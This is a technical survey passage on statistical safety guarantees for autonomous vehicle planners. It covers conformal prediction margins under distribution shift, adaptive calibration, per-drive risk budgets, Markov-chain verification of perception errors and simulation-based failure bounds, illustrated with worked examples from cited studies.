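The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. In the following example, engineers calibrated a margin of 0.8 metres on one set of roads, and the vehicle now drives on another.

| Error in the measured position | Recordings | New road |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 metres | 90% | 86% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 metres | 9% | 8% |
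| More than 0.8 metres | 1% | 6% |

If the distributions differ in no other way, the largest difference is 5 percentage points, for errors above 0.8 metres, so d = 0.05.

In the old conditions, the event "the error is at most the margin" has a probability of at least 1 − α. Moving to the new conditions lowers the probability of any event by at most d. The coverage is therefore at least

1 − α − d.

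With α = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the bound is 0.94. The road in the table has a coverage of exactly 0.94, so d alone cannot give a better bound. For many shifts, the bound is far below the actual coverage. In the dark-winter example, the share of night-time encounters rises by 25 percentage points, so d can be as high as 0.25 and the bound falls to 0.74, while the actual coverage is 0.951.

Engineers who know d can compensate for it by choosing a stricter rank. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the rule in *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming*, crediting Barber and colleagues. To keep a coverage of 1 − α on the new road, engineers take the recorded error at the level 1 − α + d. For α = 0.01 and d = 0.005, this is the 99.5% level, which requires at least 199 recordings instead of 99, and d = 0.009 requires at least 999. When d reaches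 0.01, the level is 100% and the margin becomes infinite. For d = 0.05, the level would be 104%, which is impossible.

Collecting more recordings on the old roads doesn't remove this barrier. Only recordings from the new conditions help. A shift of size d allows a share d of the new errors to be larger than any recorded error, and once d is at least the limit α, these errors alone can use up the whole limit. If α is one in a million, a change that affects one encounter in a million is enough to do this.

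Estimating d is also hard. Two lists of 1,000 errors from the same sensor in the same street contain hardly any identical values, so comparing them value by value would put d close to 1. Engineers can group the errors into ranges, as in the table, but this hides any difference within a range. They also need many recordings from the new road to notice a change in the rare errors. Showing with 95% confidence that the margin fails there in at most 1% of encounters takes about 300 encounters without a failure. They could calibrate a new margin with only 99 recordings from the new road, and would then not need d. A bound on d is therefore mainly useful when engineers can justify it without a large sample from the new road.

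### Small regions with similar errors

Wang and colleagues derive such a bound by assuming that errors change gradually. Their method applies to forecasts of where a pedestrian will walk, and the error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. Calibration works as it does for detections. The method divides all combinations of the car's state, the pedestrian's state and the car's planned inputs into regions, and calculates a separate margin for each. A new planner may visit the states within a region more or less often than the old one did. If the error distribution changes by at most L per metre in total variation distance, and the region is D metres across, this shift in visits changes the distribution of errors in the region by at most d = L·D.

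Suppose L is 0.002 per metre and α is 0.01. In a region 3 metres across, d is at most 0.006, so the engineers need the 99.6% level and at least 249 recordings from that region. In a region 5 metres across, d can reach 0.01 and no finite margin is possible. Smaller regions reduce d, but the engineers then need data for more of them. If five quantities, such as the two speeds and the distance, are each divided into ten ranges, there are 100,000 regions. At 249 recordings each, the engineers need about 25 million recordings.

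Wang and colleagues tested the method in simulated driving among pedestrians who react to the car. They report success rates above 99.5% and higher average speeds than the methods they compared it with. They acknowledge that errors can change abruptly when a pedestrian switches from yielding to crossing. L is very large near that point, where a vehicle most needs a reliable margin. The method also assumes that the vehicle observes every position perfectly, so its margin covers forecasting errors but not perception errors.

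### Robust conformal prediction with a bounded divergence

Robust conformal prediction sets a margin that is valid for every distribution within a chosen distance d of the recorded one. The simplest version raises the coverage level by d. Other versions measure distance differently, so they cover different shifts.

Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of each outcome. Suppose a margin has a coverage of β in the old conditions and the divergence is at most ε. The coverage z in the new conditions then satisfies

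z·ln(z/β) + (1 − z)·ln((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ε.

With β = 0.99 and ε = 0.059, the smallest z that satisfies this is 0.94, so the loss is the same as in the table. This time, engineers can restore the 0.99 with a margin that has a coverage of about 0.99999 in the old conditions, but that requires nearly 100,000 recordings instead of 99.

The remedy works because a finite ε rules out the most dangerous kind of shift, in which new conditions produce errors that were impossible in the old ones. The KL divergence is infinite for any such shift. Snow on the lens could cause one the first time the vehicle encounters it.

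Prashar applies the method to a car among other vehicles that react to it. The planner compares each vehicle's movement with the forecasts it made up to 2 seconds earlier. If a forecast was wrong by more than a threshold, the planner treats that vehicle as an outlier and enlarges its margin, while the margins for the other vehicles stay as they are. To estimate the divergence, the planner takes the recorded errors and multiplies them by

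1/(1 − γ·exp(−s²/(2h²))),

where s is the distance between the two vehicles and γ and h are parameters. With γ = 0.5 and h = 10 metres, for example, the errors grow by 43% at a distance of 10 metres and by less than 1% at 30 metres. The planner then calculates the divergence between the original and the enlarged errors, and from it the new margin.

The weak point is the formula for enlarging the errors, which Prashar calls heuristic. The divergence measures the shift that the formula produces, but the other driver may behave quite differently. If the formula underestimates the real shift, the guarantee fails.

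Prashar tested the planner in BITS, a traffic simulator in which the other vehicles imitate recorded human driving. He varied their speeds by up to 20% and added new vehicles every 4 seconds to increase interaction. He accepted a failure probability of 20% and calculated the margins from 4,891 recorded errors. He reports better safety with less caution. Two practical choices weaken the guarantee further. Prashar used the smallest margin for all time steps because the margins were similar. He also let the planner violate the distance constraint at a penalty, because errors in the vehicles' measured orientation disturbed the calculation.

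### Calibration on generated data

Because engineers can't record every combination of traffic, light and weather, they can train a model to generate errors for the missing ones. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, do this with a diffusion model, a type of neural network used in many image generators. They assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, determines how the errors are distributed. The vehicle measures this quantity while driving, the model generates errors for the measured value, and the vehicle calculates a conformal margin from them.

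The generated errors differ somewhat from the real ones, so the margin needs a correction. Suppose every generated error can be paired with a real one that differs from it by at most ε. If a generated error is within the margin, its real partner is within the margin plus ε, so adding ε to the margin restores the coverage. The smallest ε that allows such a pairing is the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Rahaman and colleagues also describe a more general measure, the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows a share ρ of the pairs to differ by any amount. The engineers then also have to raise the level by ρ, which must again be smaller than α.

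Rahaman and colleagues estimate ε either by comparing generated errors with a small set of real ones from the same conditions, or by calculating a bound from how accurately the model removes noise during training. The calculated bound limits the root-mean-square difference within pairs of generated and real errors, but the experiments use it as a limit on the largest difference, though a few pairs could differ by more. For conditions with no real data, the researchers pool data from the most similar recorded conditions.

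The method was tested in a simulated two-lane corridor with one controlled vehicle and two moving obstacles. In the calibration data the obstacles kept to their lanes. In ten test environments they drifted towards or across the middle, a little further in each one. The vehicle estimated this shift by briefly observing the obstacles' sideways speed at the start. The accepted failure probability was 10%. When the vehicle planned only once, at the start, it often violated the safety distance using the old calibration data, and did so in some environments using generated data without the correction. With the correction, it reached the required coverage in all ten environments, with almost no violations. When it replanned at every step, it had fewer collisions even where coverage was poor, because each new plan corrected the errors of the last.

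Rahaman and colleagues trained the generator on every second environment, which made the test easier because four of the five unseen environments lay between two used in training. The approach also depends on choosing the right quantity to observe. A model that generates errors according to traffic density won't produce a larger margin when a dirty lens causes the errors. Planning can also be too slow. With 500 to 1,000 generated errors, it took up to half a second per step, but the simulated vehicle needed a new plan every 0.125 seconds. A manufacturer could avoid this delay by calculating margins in advance for a range of densities and storing them in a table.

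### When the planner changes the traffic

Rahaman and colleagues leave other road users' reactions to future work. Those reactions create a circular problem, because the margin determines how the vehicle drives, the driving determines how pedestrians move, and their movements determine how large the margin has to be. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) solves this by changing the planner in small steps and adding a reserve at each step.

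They begin with a margin r that is large enough to be safe, drive many times with it and record how far pedestrians deviate from their forecast paths. The conformal rank gives a value q, which would be a sufficient margin if the planner stayed as it is. If engineers now change the margin to r′, the vehicle will drive differently and the pedestrians may deviate more. The method assumes that a change of 1 metre in the margin shifts the pedestrians' paths by at most κ metres. The new margin is therefore large enough if

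r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|.

When q is smaller than r, the margin can shrink. The absolute value is then r − r′, and solving for r′ gives

r′ = (q + κ·r)/(1 + κ).

When q is larger than r, the margin has to grow, and the same calculation gives

r′ = (q − κ·r)/(1 − κ).

Suppose r is 2 metres, the recorded drives give q = 1 metre, and κ is 0.3. The new margin is then 1.6/1.3 = 1.23 metres. If q stays at 1 metre in later rounds, the margin falls to 1.05 and then to 1.01 metres. Every planner in this series has a valid margin before its first drive, whereas a planner that went straight from 2 metres to 1 would have no such guarantee.

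The margin must grow much more if pedestrians react strongly. With r = 1 metre and q = 1.2 metres, the new margin is 1.29 metres for κ = 0.3 but 3 metres for κ = 0.9. If κ is 1 or more, no margin satisfies the inequality, since each increase could provoke an even larger reaction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the margins settle near a fixed value if κ is below one third.

In their experiment, a simulated car drove past a pedestrian who moved away from it, a reaction the forecast ignored. Each plan covered only half a second. The margin settled within a few rounds, and coverage stayed above the required 90% throughout. However, κ was sometimes above 1, so the team estimated it during the experiment and used it as a tuning parameter. The experiment therefore shows that the update rule works in this case but doesn't test the theorem. Pedestrians who suddenly decide to cross also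 violate the assumption behind κ, as in the method of Wang and colleagues, because a small change in the car's speed can change their path by several metres.

Every round needs fresh recordings, and the number depends on the statistical method. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use an inequality that subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from α, where n is the number of drives and 1 − δ the confidence. With α = 1% and 95% confidence, a finite margin requires about 15,000 drives per round. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams of robots and calculates the rank from the binomial distribution instead, which requires only 299 drives for the same guarantee.

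### Margins inside a controller

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues extended their method to controllers based on barrier functions in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026). The uncertain quantity is the error of the model that predicts how the vehicle responds to a command. The paper gives an example in which a conformal margin makes a safe system unsafe.

In this example, a vehicle has to stay on one side of a line, but its model has the steering direction reversed, so the vehicle moves towards the line when the model predicts it will move away. In the recorded drives, the vehicle receives a constant command that the model predicts will bring it closer to the line. It actually moves away, so every recorded drive is safe. The engineers measure the model error on these drives and build the conformal margin into the controller. The margin makes the controller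 more cautious, so it chooses commands that the model predicts will move the vehicle away from the line, and the vehicle crosses the line in every drive. The recordings contained a large model error but no drive in which the controller used the model to steer.

The remedy is again to change the margin in steps, with a reserve. The team tested it on a simulated robot navigating a maze of 17 round obstacles. The required coverage was 90%, and each of the 20 rounds used 200 recorded drives and 500 test drives.

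| How the margin was set | Drives in which the model error stayed within the margin | Drives without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated each round, without a reserve | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated each round, with a reserve | 99.8% | 100% |

Recalibrating without a reserve fell just short of the required coverage, because each margin came from drives with the previous controller. There were no collisions with any method, so the experiment doesn't show that the reserve made the robot safer. Calibrating once was also enough in another test, where the task was to balance a simulated pendulum. κ is also hard to calculate from theory, because the bound grows exponentially with the length of the drive. Engineers can estimate κ from data instead, but with some loss of confidence.

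### Adjusting the margin after every error

The remedies so far require a limit on the shift. Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, requires none. It enlarges the margin after each failure and reduces it slightly after each success. Let a be the failure rate that the planner currently permits. If a is 0.1, for example, the planner uses the margin that 10% of recorded errors exceed. After each decision, the planner updates the rate:

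new a = a + η·(α − e),

where α is the target, η is a step size, and e is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise. If a falls to zero or below, the margin is infinite.

Adding up T updates gives the average failure rate. The rate a starts at a₁, and the updates add η·α a total of T times and subtract η once for every failure. If E is the number of failures, the final value is a₁ + η·(α·T − E), so

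E = α·T + (a₁ − final a)/η.

The final value of a can't be lower than −η, because a failure lowers a by less than η, and no failure can happen while the margin is infinite. So the number of failures is at most α·T + a₁/η + 1. With α, a₁ and η all equal to 0.1, a planner has at most 102 failures in 1,000 decisions. The proof uses only addition, so it holds for any sequence of errors, including one that an attacker chooses.

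This average is a poor guide to any particular decision. Suppose the vehicle makes nine easy measurements of the parked container's position, then a hard one of an oncoming car in low sun.

| Decision | What the vehicle measures | Permitted rate a | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Container | 0.10 | Large enough |
| 2 | Container | 0.11 | Large enough |
| 9 | Container | 0.18 | Large enough |
| 10 | Oncoming car | 0.19 | Too small |
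| 11 | Container | 0.10 | Large enough |

After the tenth decision, the rate is back at its starting value and the pattern can repeat forever. The vehicle then has a failure rate of exactly 10%, which matches the theorem, but its margin is too small for every oncoming car. Each of the nine easy decisions made things worse by reducing the margin. At ten decisions a second, the vehicle can offset a failure by waiting behind the container for less than a second. With a target of 1%, the pattern would need 99 easy decisions, or about ten seconds.

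The correction also comes too late, because the margin grows after the failure with the oncoming car, when the car may already have passed. Wang and colleagues criticise this delay in sudden interactions, and Rahaman and colleagues point out that a guarantee on the average over time doesn't ensure safety at each moment. Separate rates for oncoming cars and parked obstacles would prevent the exchange in the table, but failures could still cluster within each group, for example if all failures with oncoming cars happened on foggy days.

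Conformal decision theory applies the same rule to the vehicle's behaviour without calculating a margin for the errors. The planner has a setting λ for how boldly it drives, such as how small a gap it accepts. After each decision, it receives a loss L, which could be 1 if another driver had to brake hard and 0 otherwise. With ε as the highest acceptable average loss, the update is

new λ = λ + η·(ε − L).

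As before, the long-run average loss is at most ε, provided that some cautious setting keeps the loss low enough. The planner can ignore the many perception errors that don't lead to harm, even large ones. Prashar objects that the method can still make a vehicle too cautious and that its parameters need careful tuning. The method also can't prevent harm from clustering, and a vehicle that learned only from collisions would have to cause some in order to learn.

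### Whether a vehicle can observe its errors

Both adaptive methods assume that the planner gets feedback after each decision on whether it was wrong. On the road, that feedback can come only from the planner's own percepts. The planner can check a forecast once the forecast time has passed, which is how Prashar's planner finds outliers. A 2-second forecast takes 2 seconds to check, and in that time a car at 10 metres per second covers 20 metres. The planner can also check an earlier distance measurement. Once an oncoming car is close enough for the sensors to locate it accurately, the planner can calculate roughly where it was a few seconds earlier.

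Missed objects are harder to check. If the detector misses a motorcycle at 80 metres, it usually finds it later, at 30 metres, and the planner can then record the miss. But if the motorcycle turns into a side street first, the planner records a success and reduces its margin, even though the detector made a dangerous error.

The update rule brings the rate of observed failures to α, so if the planner observes only a share p of its failures, the true rate is α/p. With a target of 1%, the true rate is 2% if the planner observes half of its failures and 10% if it observes one in ten. The vehicle can't determine p from its own perception, because it would have to count the failures it doesn't observe.

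Manufacturers can estimate p by having people label recordings afterwards, or by fitting some vehicles with additional, more accurate sensors. Labelling takes days or weeks, which is fast enough to recalibrate after a software update or a move to a new city, but too slow for conditions that change within hours, such as fog.

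## From one decision to a whole drive

Apart from the adaptive methods, which count failures over time, the guarantees so far cover only one decision or one planned path. A vehicle makes thousands of decisions on a drive, so the drive can be far too risky even if each decision meets its risk limit.

### Asking again until the lane looks clear

The perception system discussed earlier outputs "clear" in 0.2% of cases when the oncoming lane is occupied. With a limit of 0.01 per decision, the planner may pull out on "clear". On any other output, the vehicle waits behind the container and the planner checks again a tenth of a second later. Suppose traffic keeps the lane occupied for 5 seconds, which allows 50 queries. If errors are independent between frames, the chance of at least one false clearance within n queries is 1 − 0.998ⁿ.

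| Queries while the lane is occupied | Same error in every frame | Independent errors | Worst case for any correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.00996 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.100 |

With independent errors, the risk exceeds 0.01 at the sixth query, half a second after the first. In the worst case, no encounter has more than one false clearance, so the 50 probabilities of 0.002 add up to 0.10. Persistent errors reduce the risk here, although they made the guard conditions over many cells so unreliable.

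The simplest remedy is to set a risk limit for the whole encounter and count queries against it. If the limit is 0.01 and each query has a risk of at most 0.002, the planner can make five queries, because their total risk is at most 5 × 0.002 = 0.01 whatever the correlation between them. Querying once a second instead of ten times makes them last 5 seconds. After that, the vehicle has to wait for something else, such as a remote operator. If the planner restarted the count after every passing car, the total risk could reach 20% after 20 cars.

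A planner can also keep making queries indefinitely if it applies a stricter limit each time. It might allow a false-clearance rate of 0.005 for the first query, 0.0025 for the second, and half the previous rate for each one after that, so the total never exceeds 0.01. By the tenth query, however, the guard condition must fail no more than about once in 100,000 times, and few detectors provide evidence that strong.

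The benefit of requiring two "clear" outputs in a row depends on how errors are correlated between frames. If errors are independent, the requirement cuts the risk over 50 queries from 0.095 to about 0.0002, and an empty lane still passes in the first two frames 64% of the time. If errors persist, the second output adds nothing and the risk remains 0.002. In the worst case, false clearances come in pairs and the risk is 0.05.

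Engineers can replay whole encounters, as they would to test a whole guard condition, and count those with at least one false clearance. They then don't have to guess how errors persist from one decision to the next.

### Risk already taken

Adding up the risk becomes harder when the planner changes its path on the way. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) gives an example with three obstacles and a 30% limit on the collision risk of the whole run. The robot's first path has risks of 20%, 5% and 5% at the three obstacles, which add up to the limit. Once the robot has safely passed the first obstacle, the planner switches to a path with risks of 20% and 10% at the other two. Both plans total 30% and so meet the limit, yet the risk of the whole run is up to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%. The paper puts it above 65%, but that would take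 three stretches with a 30% risk each.

Axelrod and colleagues therefore require that the risk already taken plus the risk still to come never exceeds the limit, a condition they call absolute safety. After the first obstacle, the robot has used 20 of its 30 percentage points of allowed risk, so it may continue on the old path, which uses the remaining 10, but may not switch to the new one. In a simulated example, a robot saw an obstacle more precisely halfway along its route and switched to a shorter path without exceeding its limit.

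Their check is fast enough to repeat during the run. It enlarges each obstacle's estimated outline until it touches the planned path, then calculates the probability that the true obstacle extends beyond the enlarged outline. The sum of these probabilities over all obstacles is an upper bound on the remaining risk. One example with a total risk of 0.0022% took six collision checks per obstacle. The calculation assumes that the obstacles are stationary and that the errors in their estimated faces are Gaussian. Under that assumption, some risk limits can be too strict for any path to meet.

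Axelrod and colleagues consider a limit on the average risk over all runs too weak. Suppose the limit is 1% and the planner tosses a coin, taking a path with a 1.5% risk on heads and one with a 0.5% risk on tails. Its average risk is 1%, but on heads it takes a path known to exceed the limit. A planner could do the same without a coin by using noise in the sensor readings to choose between paths. Axelrod and colleagues therefore require the limit to hold for every possible sequence of observations. For the container, this means limiting the chance that the lane is occupied after the percept "clear", and error rates alone are not enough to do that.

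Even when the risk limit must hold for every sequence of observations, a planner can postpone part of its plan if the planner is certain to learn more later. A vehicle could edge out from behind the container, relying on a better view to decide how to continue. If a van then blocks the view, the vehicle is in the oncoming lane without a safe plan. Absolute safety rules this out by requiring the vehicle to always have a complete plan within the limit, such as returning behind the container. The paper proves that absolute safety is equivalent to the limit for every sequence of observations if information may stop arriving at any time.

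Under a lifetime risk limit, a car that had used up its allowance in its first year could never move again, even though past risks don't make its next manoeuvre more dangerous. A limit that renews with every encounter or hour makes more sense for road vehicles, but it bounds only the rate of risk, so the total can still grow. With a limit of one in a million per encounter and two encounters an hour, the total risk over 10,000 hours can reach 2%.

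### A fresh limit for every plan

The planner in *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2019) resets its risk limit even more often. It estimates what each nearby driver intends, such as going straight or yielding, by comparing the recent positions of that driver's car with manoeuvres that people drove in a simulator. It then searches the possible sequences of its own manoeuvres and discards any whose probability of a near collision exceeds a limit Δ. At the next step it estimates the intentions again and makes a new plan with the same Δ.

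The tests used the CARLA simulator, with 1,000 trials per planner, and covered a left turn across oncoming traffic and lane changes among three slower cars.

| Planner | Left turns without a collision | Average time | Lane changes without a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious fixed assumption about the other cars | 100% | 9.6 s | 100% | 26.7 s |
| Optimistic fixed assumption | 56.8% | 4.8 s | 28.6% | 19.2 s |
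| Turns when the oncoming car brakes | 82.1% | 8.9 s | not tested | not tested |
| Estimated intentions, Δ = 0.1% | 100% | 8.6 s | 100% | 24.7 s |
| Estimated intentions, Δ = 1% | not in the table | not in the table | 99.8% | 23.2 s |

At the left turn, the planner identified the other driver's manoeuvre correctly in 96.2% of cases. Most of its mistakes were dangerous ones, in which it took a car that was going straight for one that was slowing down. With a small Δ these mistakes did no harm, because the planner waited until it was nearly certain, and it was very rarely both certain and wrong. With a larger Δ it sometimes turned in front of a car that did not yield, and at Δ = 1 it behaved like the optimistic planner. The limit is therefore only as good as the estimated probabilities. If the planner is 99.95% sure that a car will yield, it meets Δ = 0.1% and turns, whether or not that confidence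 is justified.

The experiment also can't confirm the limit of 0.1%, since 1,000 trials without a collision only show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.3%. Two simplifications in the planner weaken the guarantee: it assumes perfect perception of positions and, to save time, treats every predicted possibility with a probability below 0.01% as impossible. Ten of these possibilities could together have a probability close to the 0.1% limit.

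Each plan covers only the next two manoeuvres, and Huang and colleagues aim for five plans a second. At that rate, the planner makes 24 plans during a 4.8-second turn. In the worst case, each plan uses its full 0.1% risk limit before the next replaces it, so the turn could carry a risk of 2.4%. More recent planners apply their limits over different stretches. Gracia and colleagues limit the risk in a single time step, while Ravichandran and colleagues limit it over a robot's whole trajectory.

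The small error rates that guarantees on forecasts allow add up in the same way. In *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees*, Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on recordings from a Californian highway to predict the set of paths a neighbouring car might take in the next 3 seconds. After calibration on 63,786 recorded segments, the rate at which a car left the predicted set was at most 0.039%, with 99% confidence. An hour has 1,200 intervals of 3 seconds, so at that rate each neighbouring car would leave its predicted set about once in two hours. In separate data the rate was 0.016%, or about once in five hours. Chen and colleagues point out that leaving the set need not cause a crash, and that the connection between the two needs more research.

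### From an error table to a Markov chain

A Markov chain models what the vehicle does after an error, which adding up risks leaves out. For each true state s, the error table gives the probability of each percept. The controller turns the percept into a command, which moves the vehicle to its next state. The probability of moving from s to s′ is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all percepts whose command leads from s to s′.

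Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The chain has two states in which the car is still moving: "far", 30 metres from the pedestrian, and "near", 15 metres from the pedestrian. If the detector finds the pedestrian in either state, the car brakes at 5 m/s² and stops within 10 metres. If it misses the pedestrian in "far", the car reaches "near", and if it misses again, the car hits the pedestrian.

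| State | Car stops | Car reaches "near" | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Near | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |

The calculation runs backwards from the collision. In "near" the risk is 0.01, so in "far" it is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. With hundreds of states, a model checker does the same calculation. It can also check requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the car never hits the pedestrian and eventually passes the crossing". Requiring the car to pass the crossing rules out a car that avoids the pedestrian by never moving. Badithela and colleagues use requirements of this type.

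Engineers know the miss rates only approximately, so they can use a range for each rate, as Cleaveland and colleagues do, and bound the risk with the highest value in each range. If the true miss rate is between 0.08 and 0.13 in "far" and between 0.004 and 0.02 in "near", the risk is at most 0.13 × 0.02 = 0.0026 and at least 0.0003.

With more than two percepts, the worst values can't all occur together, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Suppose that in "near" the detector may also mistake the pedestrian for a waste bin, in which case the car brakes only lightly and hits the pedestrian 30% of the time. Let the probability range from 0.004 to 0.02 for a miss, from 0.005 to 0.05 for "waste bin" and from 0.95 to 0.99 for "pedestrian". The model checker assigns the most dangerous percept, a miss, its maximum probability of 0.02. "Waste bin" is the next most dangerous,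 but it can't reach its maximum of 0.05, because "pedestrian" must have a probability of at least 0.95, which leaves only 0.03. The worst risk in "near" is therefore 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.029.

If the planner can choose between actions, the chain becomes a Markov decision process, and the model checker computes the worst case for each choice. At 5 metres per second, for example, the car needs only 2.5 metres to stop, which leaves room for a third look at the pedestrian, say at 8 metres. If the miss rate for that look is also at most 0.02, the risk in the example without waste bins falls to 0.13 × 0.02 × 0.02, or about one in 19,000.

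All these products rely on the chain's central assumption, that the next step depends only on the current state and not on how the car got there. But a detector that misses a pedestrian in dark clothes at 30 metres is more likely to miss them again at 15. If every miss in "near" involved someone the detector had already missed in "far", the risk of a collision would be 0.02, about eight times the 0.0026. Using ranges for the rates does not correct this error. Engineers can correct it by splitting "near" into two states, one for pedestrians the detector has already missed and one for the rest, and measuring a separate miss rate for each, but every such split needs its own recordings.

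### Taxiways and racetracks

In 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues built such a chain for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from camera images. They used one error table for all images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* replaces that table with separate ones for bright and dark images. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones.

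The model divides the aircraft's distance from the line into five ranges and its heading into three, which makes 15 states. An aircraft more than 8 metres from the line, or more than 35 degrees off course, has failed. A scenario is 20 time steps in one kind of light. For each scenario, a model checker calculates a single table that gives the probability, from each starting state, of failing and of ending in each of the 15 states. Multiplying these tables gives the result for any sequence of scenarios. Preparing the tables took about 80 seconds, whereas analysing 64 bright scenarios in one piece took 482 seconds.

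If the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and on course, the worst-case failure probabilities over two scenarios are as follows.

| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table overstates the danger in good light tenfold and understates it in the dark. Darkness at the start is slightly worse than at the end, perhaps because the aircraft enters the bright stretch already off course. These figures are still optimistic in one respect, because the chain draws a new, independent percept at each step, although successive images of a dark taxiway look much alike. For aircraft that were centred and on course, the network reported 621 dark images as turned to one side and only 499 correctly. If such an error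 persists, it steers the aircraft steadily to the same side, whereas in the model an independent draw at the next step can cancel it.

The paper's other case is a small simulated racing car that perceives the track through 21 LiDAR readings. Its controller is safe on any track when its perception is correct, so every failure comes from a perception error. When the car started centred, the worst-case failure probability was 6.9% over four right turns, 33.8% over four left turns, zero over four straights, and 51.4% over a combination of a right turn, two straights and a left turn. A designer could use such figures to permit a clockwise track and forbid an anticlockwise one.

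The order in which a vehicle will meet light and dark stretches is rarely known in advance, so the paper also gives a bound that holds for any order of scenarios. If each scenario fails with probability at most ε from any starting condition in a certain set, and the surviving vehicles always end in that set, then the probability of failure over k scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The second assumption is essential because a scenario may leave a vehicle in a worse condition than it started in, and the next scenario's ε would then no longer apply.

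The paper illustrates the condition with two states from which a scenario fails with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. The set contains every mixture in which neither state has more than 70% of the probability. The paper gives ε = 0.15, but a vehicle with a 70% chance of being in the worse state fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17.

For bright taxiways the rule works with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 9.6% after ten scenarios and 63% after 100. If light and dark may alternate in any order, ε rises to 0.306 and the bound reaches 67% after three scenarios. For right turns and straights on the racetrack, ε is 0.13, so the bound for four segments is 43%, compared with the 6.9% calculated for four right turns from a centred start. For straights alone, ε is zero, so the bound stays at zero however long the track is. The paper advises caution about the size of its probabilities, because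 its models greatly simplify both systems. The models also treat measured rates as exact, without intervals.

### When the driving policy fails too

A car can perceive a hazard correctly and still respond wrongly. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* models both perception and response failures with a continuous-time Markov chain. Its eight main states record whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is driving faster or slower than 15 metres per second, and whether it has to brake. The transition rates between these states come from recordings of human drivers. Whenever the car has to brake for a hazard, its perception may miss the hazard, or its driving policy may respond wrongly. An accident above 15 metres per second counts as serious.

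| What can fail | Serious accident within 9,100 hours | Minor accident within 9,100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks one hazard in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| Policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ after a correct percept | 0.012 | 0.02 |

The paper calls the difference two orders of magnitude, but its figures differ by a factor of 12 to 17. Perception failures mattered most in fast driving between intersections for serious accidents, and in slow driving at intersections for minor ones. The paper concludes that developers should improve perception for fast, free driving first.

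The ranking of policy above perception depends on the model's assumption that perception always finds an overlooked hazard, after an average delay of 0.8 to 2.9 seconds depending on the state. In the model, the car then nearly always avoids an accident. If the car has to brake for a hazard once a minute, it meets 546,000 hazards in 9,100 hours and overlooks 546 of them. A 0.001 probability of a serious accident in that time means that about one overlooked hazard in 550,000 leads to one. If one in 1,000 did, the probability would be 42%, and perception would matter far more than the policy.

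The results are better than the paper suggests, by its own measure. At 60 km/h, 9,100 hours are 546,000 kilometres, so a probability of 0.012 corresponds to one serious accident in about 45 million kilometres. Human drivers travel several million kilometres between injuries, according to the paper. However, its model leaves out accidents that even a perfect vehicle could not avoid, which human statistics include. The researchers also assumed most of the failure rates and varied them, so the model is more useful for dividing a safety target between components than for predicting accidents.

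### Bounds from simulated drives

A simulator can run the complete software, including its repeated queries, replanning and persistent errors, so nobody has to model these as a chain. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, treat each simulated run as a trial that either fails or succeeds. From the number of failures they calculate the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the failure probability. This limit depends only on the number of runs and failures, however complicated the vehicle and its surroundings are. In simulations of walking and swimming robots, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times with 100 new runs each. They allowed the limit to fall below the true value in up to 20% of repetitions, and it did so no more often than that.

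The upper limit on the failure rate becomes less reliable when engineers choose the best of several planners. Suppose they test 20 planners on 1,000 simulated drives each, and every planner really fails in 0.5% of drives. A planner with no failures in the test would get an upper limit of 0.3%, which is too low. A single planner has only a 0.7% chance of passing all 1,000 drives, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 12.5%, well above the 5% risk of error that the engineers meant to accept. Vincent and colleagues show that such comparisons need a correction. Dividing the 5% among the planners, as in the choice between guard conditions, raises the limit in this example to 0.6%.

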